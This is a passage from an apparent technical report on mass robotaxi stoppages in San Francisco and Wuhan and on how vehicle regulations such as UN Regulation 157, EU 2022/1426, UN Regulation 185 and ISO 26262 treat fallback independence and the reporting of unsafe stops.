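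## San Francisco and Wuhan: many robotaxis stopping at once

A robotaxi that stops and waits for remote staff to check its surroundings depends on someone being free to answer. In San Francisco on 20 December 2025, hundreds of Waymo cars encountered dark traffic signals, and their requests eventually arrived faster than the company's staff could answer them. In Wuhan, at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped on the evening of 31 March 2026, some of them on elevated ring roads.

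### The San Francisco power cut

A fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the local utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. If the software has low confidence that the car can go, the car requests confirmation from Waymo's remote assistance staff and waits at the junction until they reply.

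Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says that 829 cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, puts the number of these retrievals at 63 or more. Waymo notes that some stops were ordinary waits in traffic.

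*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also represents the city's police, fire and emergency departments, gives the city's account of the same day. The timeline combines the two filings.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| about noon | Some signals are already dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
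| about 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power. |
| about 5 p.m. | Requests to remote staff rise far above the usual number. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out. A stopped Waymo car blocks it, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire. Ten minutes later they are still on hold. |
| about 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. |
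| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of blocked roads than at any other time that day. |

Suspending the service prevented new trips but did not free the cars that were already waiting. Calling cars back to the depot may have added to the requests, because the cars had to cross more dark junctions on the way.

SFMTA counted 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one car. In seven, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency says it can't fully separate the cars' effect from that of the power cut, and that busy staff recorded only some of the incidents.

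### A shared pool of people

The cars had separate computers, sensors and batteries, but all depended on the same remote staff. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment, and they worked well enough in smaller power cuts, but the company acknowledges that it had to adapt them to its present scale.

A simple model shows how suddenly such a system can fail. Let a be the number of requests that arrive each minute and c the number that the staff can answer. While a stays well below c, most cars wait only briefly. If a exceeds c for T minutes, the backlog grows to (a − c)T requests, and the newest one has to wait

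(a − c)T/c minutes.

Suppose that ten people are on duty and each answer takes 30 seconds, so they can handle 20 requests a minute (c = 20). At ten requests a minute, the staff are busy half the time. If a power cut raises requests to 30 a minute, 200 cars are waiting after 20 minutes, and the newest will wait ten minutes. Once requests fall back to ten a minute, clearing the backlog takes another 20 minutes. These values are illustrative. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars.

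Dispatchers called Waymo's telephone hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had delayed answers on the hotline as well as replies to the cars, which suggests that the two shared staff or systems. On one day in June 2025, according to SFMTA, dispatchers had already made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response.

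Remote assistance also needs a working connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut disabled cellular networks and traffic signals. Waymo blames the delays on the number of requests, not on lost connections, but an earthquake could cause both problems at once.

Koopman called the stoppage an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. That fairly describes the staffing, but Waymo had also designed the cars to wait indefinitely for a reply. More staff would only have raised the number of requests needed to cause the same failure. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants regulators to set rules for remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

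Waymo's cars could stop without help, as Level 4 requires, but many of them needed a person's answer before they would start again.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo now alerts staff when requests from cars about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there cross dark junctions with fewer requests. Both changes should help in another power cut, but they will do less when something else, such as flooding or debris after an earthquake, causes hundreds of cars to request help.

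Marking an area also creates a new shared dependency. If staff mark the wrong area, every car in it may become less cautious at the same time, and a car without a connection may not receive the marking. The effect of fewer confirmations on safety depends on how often remote operators used to prevent mistakes, and Waymo's filing gives no figure for that.

A time limit would be a more general remedy. If nobody replied within, say, 30 seconds, the car would take the safest action it could alone, such as turning into a quieter street and parking. That would not always be possible, but a backlog of requests at the remote centre would no longer automatically cause a long queue of cars on the road.

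### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The Wuhan stoppage began at 8:57 p.m., according to the police report that TechNode cites. Cars stopped on main roads and elevated expressways, some of them in fast lanes. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and said that nobody was hurt. TechNode mentions several rear-end collisions. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, so about a tenth of the fleet stopped.

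A passenger named Lu Guanggu was on the Third Ring Road when his car stopped. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that what should have been a 20-minute journey took him nearly two hours. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car gave the cause as a "network issue". Lu could open the doors, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. The Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* describes other passengers who were afraid to get out in the middle lane of a ring road.

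The cars' SOS button worked for some passengers but not others. One reached staff within seconds, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another pressed it several times, but the system ended each call. That passenger then had to ring customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). As in San Francisco, people who needed help because the cars had stopped had trouble reaching the operator.

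China then suspended new permits for Level 4 vehicles and told local governments to tighten their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The industry-wide review finished in late June, and some cities resumed issuing permits, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). By August, passengers in some outer districts of Wuhan could book Apollo Go cars again.

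### An unexplained cause

Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish the results of its investigation. The Straits Times reported in July that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, and FintecDaily reported in early September that Baidu still had not. The available explanations are therefore conjecture:

- **Lost contact with the back end.** Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a failure of the driving software.
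- **A safety self-check.** An industry insider whom FintecDaily quotes thinks that an unexpected event triggered a check that stopped the cars as a precaution.

The two explanations could both be true, because a lost connection could have triggered the check. 凤凰网's July commentary, *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), presents lost communication as the established cause but cites no official finding.

Lu's experience gives Zhu's explanation some support. His car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded, so it could still drive and may have been waiting for contact or permission. But this is one passenger's account, and a fault in the driving software that cleared after a restart could have looked the same to him.

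The right remedy depends on why the cars stopped. If they stopped because they had lost their connection, they need to be able to reach the roadside without it. According to the commentary, a draft Chinese standard would require cars to handle a failure of remote assistance locally. If a self-check stopped healthy cars, Baidu also needs to correct the check, because a faulty check can stop even a car that is able to drive without a connection.

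### The chance of 100 cars stopping within an hour

Both explanations assume a shared trigger, and a short calculation shows why that is a safe assumption. Consider a fleet of 1,000 cars, each with a probability p = 0.001 of stopping and needing help in any given hour. On average, one car stops each hour. If the faults are independent, the probability that at least 100 cars stop in the same hour is

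P = Σ C(1000, k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 100 to 1,000.

This comes to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶¹. Even if every car stopped ten times as often, the probability would be only about 10⁻⁶⁴.

Now suppose the fleet also has a shared fault once a year that stops each car with probability 0.2. Each such fault will stop about 200 cars, and almost certainly more than 100.

| | Independent faults only | With one shared fault a year |
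|---|---|---|
| Probability that a particular car stops in a given hour | 0.00100 | 0.00102 |
| Probability that at least 100 cars stop in a given hour | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶¹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| How often at least 100 cars stop within an hour | Never, in practice | About once a year |

The shared fault raises each car's average rate of stopping by only about 2 per cent, so an operator or regulator who looked only at that average could easily miss it. Years without a mass stoppage would not rule it out either. If such a fault occurs on average once every five years, the chance of seeing none in three years is 55 per cent.

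Many robotaxis can stop at once for reasons other than a software bug. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons why an automated car may have to stop. Some affect only one car, but others can affect every car in an area or a whole fleet.

| Reason for stopping | Cars that may stop together | What has to happen before they can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Broken sensor | One | Repair or towing |
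| Flash ice or heavy rain | Those in the affected area | The weather improves, or somebody moves them |
| Lost radio connection | Those in one area, or the whole fleet if the back end fails | The connection returns, or the cars can move without it |
| Software error | All that encounter the triggering condition | The condition ends, or engineers correct the software |
| Dark signals | Those in the power cut that are unsure whether to cross | Remote staff answer, or the software becomes confident enough to cross |

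*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes about ten robotaxis that stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach in 2023, blocking narrow streets. It also describes several cars in Austin that pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Each car was following a sensible rule for bad weather, but several applied it at once on the same roads.

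### Why a hundred stopped cars are worse than one

According to earlier work cited by Kröger and Brettin, the safety of a stopping place depends on how often cars stop, how risky the position is and how quickly somebody resolves the situation. When many cars stop at once, resolving the situation takes longer.

Suppose a city has ten recovery crews and each needs 20 minutes to clear a car. A single stopped car is gone after 20 minutes. With 100 stopped cars, the crews clear ten every 20 minutes, so the last car leaves after 200 minutes and the average wait is 110. Together, the 100 cars spend 11,000 minutes on the road, 550 times as long as the single car. At the previous section's illustrative crash risk of 1 in 1,000 per minute, the single car has about a 2 per cent chance of a crash, while the 100 cars would have about 11 crashes. Doubling the number of stopped cars to 200 would roughly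 quadruple the total time on the road.

Congestion would make the real result worse, because the crews have to drive through the jam the cars caused. Stopped robotaxis also block each other. Stanford CIS points out that staff may have to free particular cars before others can move, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately. Other drivers can usually get around one stopped car, but several may block every convenient route, including those an ambulance needs.

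A car that chooses the best stopping place for itself may therefore make a poor choice for the fleet. Kröger and Brettin mention that a road shoulder may not have room for several vehicles. A fleet operator could reserve spaces or send cars to different streets, but doing this through a central system would add another shared dependency. Each car could instead follow simple local rules, such as never stopping in a junction if the exit is clear and not queuing behind a robotaxi with its hazard lights on.

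### Leaving a minimal risk condition

Most work on minimal risk manoeuvres covers only the period until the car stops. Kröger and Brettin examine what happens next to privately owned cars. A remote operator has to find out why the car stopped, check whether the cause has gone, and then return the car to traffic, leave it where it is or move it slowly to a better place. EU rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after self-checks, an operator or both confirm that the cause is no longer present. The standard ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction for this.

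A remote operator can add human judgement but sees the scene mainly through the car's own sensors and over its radio link. If a faulty camera caused the stop, the operator has a poorer view too. If the link failed, the operator may see nothing and be unable to send a command. Passengers, police or roadside cameras may be able to help if the operator can reach them.

Moving the car on a motorway is also risky, because the link may drop halfway through the manoeuvre, the damaged car may swerve into a faster lane, or other drivers may not expect a stationary vehicle to set off. But leaving it in a live lane may be just as unacceptable. The next section covers whether stopping there legally counts as a failure.

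To explore these choices, Kröger and Brettin drew scenario trees for five of their reasons for stopping, such as losing the main power supply. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that lead to different outcomes. In most cases the car could stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of its design or the traffic rules. The trees came from two brainstorming sessions with no more than eight participants, and the branches have no probabilities. The trees usefully list decisions an operator may face, but they cannot show which outcomes are common.

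Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should perhaps not drive where its only possible stop would be unacceptable. In Wuhan, this rule would keep a robotaxi off an elevated road unless it could reach an exit or another safe place without a connection to its back end. The rule would be strict, but an operator could test whether a car complied by disconnecting it on a closed road and seeing where it stopped.

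Tandon and colleagues sorted 11 publicly reported incidents by whether perception, planning or control needed improvement. They conclude that stopping prevents some crashes but can also block traffic and emergency crews, and they want cars to understand people at the scene. They acknowledge that their sample is small and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently, so the sample can't show how often such incidents happen. A few of the incidents are not failed stops, including some in which cars drove through emergency scenes.

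The proposal to improve remote guidance would have helped little in San Francisco if the same busy staff had provided the extra guidance. Recognising a police officer's hand signals is more promising, because the car could do it without a connection. Tandon and colleagues cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 per cent of the time, though only in controlled conditions. According to SFMTA, firefighters may try hand signals first, then speak to the company through the car's external microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control to them. A manual release that firefighters could use without waiting for the company to answer would remove the shared dependency, but it would need protection against misuse.

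### Cars that ran out of charge

A car that has stopped in a reasonable place still needs power to leave. After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, heavy traffic stranded dozens of Waymo cars in and around the Presidio, a large park. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) puts the number affected at around a dozen. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and unplanned road closures.

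SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that one disabled Waymo car nearby held up a line of others, which stopped behind it instead of driving around it. Human drivers gradually realised that the cars would not move and overtook them.

A waiting robotaxi keeps using electricity because its computers and sensors have to stay on. If these and the air conditioning draw 2.5 kilowatts, a car with 5 kilowatt-hours left will be unable to drive or report its position after two hours. Cars stuck in the same traffic jam can run out of charge at about the same time, even though they have separate electrical systems. An operator could recall cars that are low on charge before a large event, and program waiting cars to turn off whatever they don't need while they still have enough energy to reach a parking place.

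## What vehicle rules demand of the fallback

European drone rules require the device that ends a flight to be independent of the autopilot. Rules for automated cars are much less direct. They require a car to stop when it can no longer drive safely and its manufacturer to explain how it will do so. They mostly leave the manufacturer to argue, and an assessor to judge, whether the part that stops the car may share software, sensors or power with the part that failed.

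### Handing control back before stopping

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads while the person in the driver's seat does something else. The version that took effect on 4 January 2023 allows these systems to drive at up to 130 km/h. The driver has to remain available, so when something goes wrong the car normally asks them to take over (a "transition demand"). If they don't respond, the car carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre and stops.

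| Paragraph | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 5.1.1 | The system manages all situations, including failures, without unreasonable risk. |
| 5.1.6 | The system checks itself for failures at all times. |
| 5.4.2.3 | When it detects a failure that affects its ability to meet the regulation, it issues a transition demand immediately. |
| 5.4.3 | It keeps driving during the demand, and may slow down. |
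| 5.4.4.1 | If the driver does not respond, it starts the minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began. |
| 5.4.4.1.1 | After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre at once. |
| 5.5.1 | The manoeuvre ends in a standstill, in the place that reduces risk the most under the circumstances. |
| 5.5.2 | The car aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s², except very briefly or after a severe failure. |
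| 5.5.4 | After stopping, the car does not move off without manual input. |

A car that stays at 130 km/h during the ten-second wait covers about 360 metres. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another nine seconds and about 160 metres. The car therefore has to keep its lane and avoid other vehicles for 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre after detecting a failure in itself. It can do this only if enough of the system still works, so in practice the rule requires some redundancy against ordinary failures.

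These paragraphs do not require the backup parts to differ from the ones that failed. Paragraph 2.7 defines the minimum risk manoeuvre as something "the system" performs, meaning the lane keeping system itself. The manufacturer decides how much of that system to duplicate.

### Severe failures

The requirements are weaker for worse failures. A severe failure of the lane keeping system affects its safe operation and has a very low probability, "such as generally used for essential components" like an electronic control unit. A broken sensor does not count as severe unless something else makes it dangerous. Severe failures of the vehicle, such as a lost power supply, failed brakes or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, are a separate category.

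Under paragraph 5.4.4.1.1, a system may no longer be able to meet the regulation after either kind of failure, and it then only has to aim at a safe handover to the driver. Suppose one computer runs the lane keeping, the warnings and the minimum risk manoeuvre, and it fails at 130 km/h while the driver is watching a film on the car's display. The regulation requires the car to suspend the film when it issues the demand to take over, but the failed computer can't issue that demand.

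This doesn't make such a design acceptable, because the general duty in paragraph 5.1.1 still applies and an assessor could reasonably refuse a car that depends on one computer. The manufacturer must also declare which severe failures will start the manoeuvre immediately. But the assessor has two paragraphs that support different conclusions, and neither mentions a fault that affects both the system and its backup.

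The definition of a severe failure also suits hardware better than software, because engineers can rarely say whether a bug has a "very low probability".

Annex 4 comes closest to addressing shared software. Under it, manufacturers that rely on a backup system must explain how the car switches to it, how much redundancy it provides and where its effectiveness ends. If the backup is a second computer running the same program, a candid explanation would have to say that a bug in that program can stop both. The annex therefore gives the assessor a good reason to ask about shared causes of failure. But a manufacturer can explain a shared dependency without removing it.

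Paragraph 5.5.1 lists system failures among the circumstances that determine the best achievable stop, and the car's own lane is among the permitted stopping places. A car that has lost the sensors on one side because they shared a fuse can therefore comply by stopping in a live lane, even if the hard shoulder was free. Smith found the same weakness in SAE's definition of the minimal risk condition.

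### Fully automated vehicles in the European Union

A vehicle with no driver can't hand control back. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the conditions for approving such vehicles for three uses: travel within a predefined area, travel on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated parking. The regulation has since been amended, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

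The 2022 text defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Its definition of the manoeuvre that leads to this condition equates it with a "safe condition". Stolte and colleagues keep the two apart, and the Cruise robotaxi's final position shows why the distinction matters.

Under the same definitions, a fault can lie in hardware or software, and a failure occurs when a fault makes part of the system stop behaving as intended. This is broader than EASA's definition of a failure for drones, which leaves out design errors. Cruise's software behaved as its developers intended, so its decision to pull over would probably not count as a failure. It would come under "operational safety", which covers hazards in a system without faults, such as a missed detection. A manufacturer therefore has to look for shared causes both among the parts that can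 break and among the situations that the primary system and the fallback may both misread.

The application form in Annex I asks for much of the information needed to find them:

- **Structure.** The manufacturer outlines the software architecture and supplies a diagram of the system's layout and a list of its interconnections (points 17.4 and 17.6.2).
- **Outside help.** It describes functions that the vehicle gets from elsewhere, such as a back end (17.2.1.2), and the conditions that trigger a request to a remote operator (17.6.6).
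- **Failures.** It explains how the design keeps the vehicle safe under fault conditions (17.6.4) and describes the fallback strategy, including the minimal risk manoeuvre (17.6.5).

An assessor who compares these documents can see whether two computers share a power supply or a network. Shared training data and shared requirements are harder to find because they do not appear in a wiring diagram. The form has no entry for listing everything the primary system and the fallback have in common, though adding one would take little work.

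The 2022 text also limits what a remote operator can do. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator may request that a stationary vehicle move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, but must not drive it. The automated driving system still performs the driving task, so it cannot carry out the request if a software fault has disabled it. Remote help of this kind is useful when a working system cannot determine what to do, but it is not a fallback for the system's own failure.

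Unreasonable risk is defined as an *overall* level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A vehicle that avoids many ordinary crashes could therefore pass this comparison even if a rare shared fault leaves it with no working fallback. That may be the right result for public safety as a whole, but a good average can hide a fallback that is poorly separated from the primary system.

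### A UN regulation that is not yet law

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two new texts on automated driving systems, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Two steps remain before the vote results in binding law, although S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reported the vote as an adoption.

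Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the member countries on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will count as adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date, is not bound by it.

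The global technical regulation falls under a separate 1998 agreement, which also includes the United States. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), the forum establishes such a regulation by vote, and each member is then expected to start incorporating all or part of it into national law. A member that concludes it cannot do so sends the forum a written explanation. The regulation alone does not bind manufacturers.

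Both texts take a different approach from Regulation 157. They rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case, and monitoring after the vehicles are on the road, according to the Japanese co-chair in a report included in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

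### What Regulation 185 asks of a stop

The UN texts call the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition". UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for guidance to accompany both texts, explains that the requirements set out when a vehicle has to reach this condition, but not how it gets there or what the final state must be. It says the vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with hazard lights, and that the way of stopping should vary with the situation and with what the system can still do.

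That last phrase again lets the damaged system set its own standard. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) cites a requirement that limits this somewhat. A vehicle that leaves the conditions it was designed for must aim to stop in a safe location and comply with traffic rules. SAE says this applies equally to features that rely on a person to take over and to those that don't. But a vehicle may also have to stop for other reasons, and it may not reach the safe location it aims for.

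The forum's experts had not settled how the two kinds of feature should differ. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records a recommendation from April to leave an explanation of this out of the guidance until the next phase of work. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) shows that the fallback requirements were still changing shortly before the vote. Since then, governments have proposed further changes, which the website GlobalAutoRegs summarises:

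- Canada wants the regulation to require that the vehicle *select* a mitigated risk condition as well as try to reach it, and to name a lane, a shoulder and a parking space as possible resting positions.
- Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European safety group want a vehicle that relies on a fallback user to stop by itself when there is too little time for a safe handover.
- The United Kingdom lists the definition of the mitigated risk condition itself among the open questions.

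None of these proposals would require an independent fallback. Canada's would help with one kind of shared fault, because a manufacturer would have to show how the vehicle chooses its stop and which information it uses. Cruise's software went wrong when making that choice.

Section 4.1.3.2 of the draft global regulation, which covers collisions, bears even more directly on the Cruise case. In a letter to NHTSA, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, quotes it as including "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent". This requirement is much like the rule that would have prevented the dragging. The Alliance objects that police or firefighters may be far away, a fair point on a fast road.

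GlobalAutoRegs describes the guidance document as explanation and examples "without introducing new obligations". The forum is due to consider it in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027.

### Independence through the safety case

A rule can require an independent fallback through the safety case, even if its text never mentions independence. Suppose a manufacturer claims that its robotaxi will reach the roadside after the main computer fails, because a second computer takes over. That claim is true only if whatever stops the first computer leaves the second one working. An assessor can ask for evidence of this, and the manufacturer's argument is incomplete without it.

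Carmakers usually look for the evidence with the methods of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard that BMW's framework also relies on. The standard calls two failures dependent if the probability that both occur is not simply the product of their separate probabilities:

P(A and B) ≠ P(A) × P(B).

ISO 26262 calls two parts independent only if neither common-cause failures nor cascading failures can lead to a breach of a safety requirement. In a cascading failure, one part fails and brings down the other, as when a crashing program fills the memory that another program needs. Protection against cascading failures alone is a weaker property, called freedom from interference. A manufacturer that has separated two programs in memory has shown only this weaker property, since the programs may still contain the same bug.

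For the robotaxi, the analysis might run like this:

| Shared part | How it could disable both computers | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| 12-volt supply | A short circuit drains it | A separate reserve battery behind a fuse |
| Positioning library | A wrong calculation puts both on the wrong road | A second method, or a check against lane markings |
| Wheel-speed sensors | A stuck value misleads both about speed | Motion sensors, which are good enough for a few seconds |
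| Requirements document | It leaves out a case, so both mishandle it | A separate hazard review and tests that other people wrote |

For each row, the manufacturer has to remove the shared part, show that its failure leads to a safe state, or argue that the remaining risk is low enough. The argument is mostly qualitative because beta factors are hard to estimate.

The standard also gives manufacturers a financial reason to do this analysis. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. A manufacturer may meet a grade D requirement with two channels that each follow the less costly methods of grade B, provided the channels are sufficiently independent. Duplicating the same software generally does not qualify. ISO 26262 is therefore clearer about software copies than the failure provisions of Regulation 157 are.

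The same incentive can also tempt a manufacturer to overstate how independent its channels are. ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions. If two working systems both fail to recognise an overturned lorry, the hazard falls under ISO 21448, which covers inadequate performance. A safety case that uses only ISO 26262 could therefore show excellent separation of computers and power supplies and still miss the most likely shared cause of failure, that both trained models fail to recognise the same things.

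### What an assessor can check

The process now depends on how well the assessor examines the manufacturer's argument. The assessor can trace each claim to its evidence, ask for the list of shared parts, and have the manufacturer disable some of them on a test track. A skilled assessor who does this will probably find a shared fuse or a shared map. For several reasons, the process is likely to work less well when the shared part is software.

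According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom reported in September 2026 that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. The UK asked whether to align, simplify or remove the section on assessment.

Another problem arises when one company supplies the driving system and another builds the vehicle. The UK and its vehicle approval agency are considering whether authorities could approve a driving system as a separate unit, so that it would not need a full new assessment for every model. They list withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties. Identifying common causes of failure often requires information from both companies, since the supplier knows which code its two computers share and the vehicle maker knows which battery feeds them.

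"End-to-end" driving systems, in which a single trained model does everything from perception to decision, pose a newer difficulty. Japan has asked the forum to consider rules for them, and mentions their limited transparency and the trouble investigators would have in finding the cause of a crash. With a conventional system, an assessor can at least ask whether the fallback uses the same object tracker, but an end-to-end model has no separate tracker. If the fallback or the checker was built from the same model, the manufacturer would have to measure how often both fail on the same scenes, as developers of language models need to do for their monitors.

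### Should the rule name independence?

There is a reasonable case for leaving the word out. Carmakers argue for rules that set a safety outcome and let each company choose how to achieve it. The Alliance wants this flexibility because the technology is changing quickly, and AAMVA (2026), the association of American vehicle administrators, also favours performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. A rule written in 2020 that demanded two complete driving computers might have ruled out a smaller, simpler fallback that is easier to verify.

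Full independence is also impossible, since both systems must use the same wheels and the same road. Some sharing is useful, such as the recent emergency path that UNICAR*agil*'s driving function passes to Safe Halt. A rule can also mention independence without ensuring it. For example, the checklist for common-cause failures in factory robot controls lets a design pass with the same program in both channels. The drone rules can be strict because cutting power to the motors is simple.

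The performance-based position is weak here because nobody can measure the fallback's reliability before the vehicles go on sale. Engineers can confirm on a test track that a car stops within 35 metres, but not that its fallback will survive a bug no one has found yet. Suppose a manufacturer deliberately causes failures of the main system and counts how often the fallback still stops the car. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at most 5 per cent of such failures also disable the fallback, it needs 59 successes in a row. For 0.1 per cent, the limit that followed from the strict highway target in an earlier section, it needs 2,995. That many tests is manageable, but the results apply to the road only if the failures it causes resemble the ones that will happen there. Unplugging a computer 3,000 times, for example, wouldn't test how the fallback copes with a map error it shares with the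 main system.

In a related criticism, the Alliance argues that regulating a manufacturer's internal process does not set a minimum level of safety, that the result depends on people's judgement, and that third-party review does not remove this subjectivity. It concludes that regulators should ask for measurable performance instead. But if the performance can't be measured and the review is subjective, a rule that doesn't address independence lets the manufacturer, which has the most to gain, decide whether its fallback is independent enough.

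The Alliance also worries, understandably, about confidential business information. But if the argument is confidential, researchers and competitors would rarely see it, so they could not point out a shared cause that the assessor missed.

A rule could avoid both problems by requiring evidence about sharing without prescribing a design. The European draft standard for drones comes close by requiring that no failure both make termination necessary and prevent it. A version for cars could require the manufacturer to list everything the primary system and the fallback share, including software, trained models, training data and maps. For each item, the manufacturer would have to show what happens to the stop if that item fails or is wrong. A company could still share a component if it had a good answer. Engineers who follow ISO 26262 properly have already done much of this work, so the extra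 work should be modest.

### Stops that nobody has to report

When a rule relies on an argument instead of a test, wrong arguments have to be found through experience on the road, so the reporting rules are nearly as important as the approval itself.

Under the UN texts, a manufacturer must report when a vehicle needed to reach a mitigated risk condition but failed to. In April 2026, SAE's *ADS* proposed revised wording for this requirement. According to SAE, the regulatory text did not require a report when a vehicle reached the condition but stopped in an unsafe place, a term the regulation does not define, or when it came into conflict with other traffic on the way to its stop.

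SAE was describing a draft two months before the vote, but the adopted wording probably still has the same gap. The published summary of the late amendments mentions fallback requirements and data recording but no new duty to report unsafe stopping places. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in July the experts removed a passage about the chosen stop location from the proposed guidance. They also postponed to the next phase the question of a stopping place that may have contributed to a later collision.

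The July guidance replaced the passage on location with a new example of a failed stop, in which the vehicle does not reach a safe state "in accordance with the manufacturers defined response" in the safety case. Whether a stop must be reported as a failure therefore depends on the manufacturer's own plan. If the plan allows the car to stop in the middle lane of a tunnel after losing its map, that stop does not count as a failure. A regulator would hear about it only if another reporting rule applied, for instance because somebody was hurt.

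The Wuhan stoppage would be an awkward case under this approach. If the cars were programmed to stop in a fast lane when they lost their connection, each one achieved its minimal risk condition.

Crash reports are a poor substitute for reports of the stops themselves. At the illustrative crash risk used earlier, a regulator who receives only crash reports would learn of roughly one in 50 cars that stand in a live lane for 20 minutes. By then the same shared fault might have stopped many other cars, and each of those stops would have been a warning without a crash.

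Requiring manufacturers to report every bad stop could bury the serious cases under thousands of trivial ones, because robotaxis stop often and "unsafe place" is hard to define. A workable rule could use simple thresholds that need no judgement about blame. For example, a manufacturer might report any unplanned stop of more than two minutes in a live lane on a fast road, and any hour in which more than a set share of its fleet stops. The second threshold would catch the common causes that matter most.

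The next phase could take up these ideas, but the group responsible has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments. By then, Regulation 185 could have been in force for two years.

### The United States

The United States does not yet have a federal performance standard for automated driving systems. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that one is being developed with the help of a three-year, $5 million partnership with a group of SAE consortia. Meanwhile, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the existing safety standards, which cover features such as brakes and lights but not how a driverless car would stop after its computer failed.

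NHTSA requires reports under a standing order, which it revised in 2025. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes the order as covering crashes. Before the order, the agency learned of crashes involving automation from the press, the police or companies that chose to tell it. The order does not require a report when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without touching anything.

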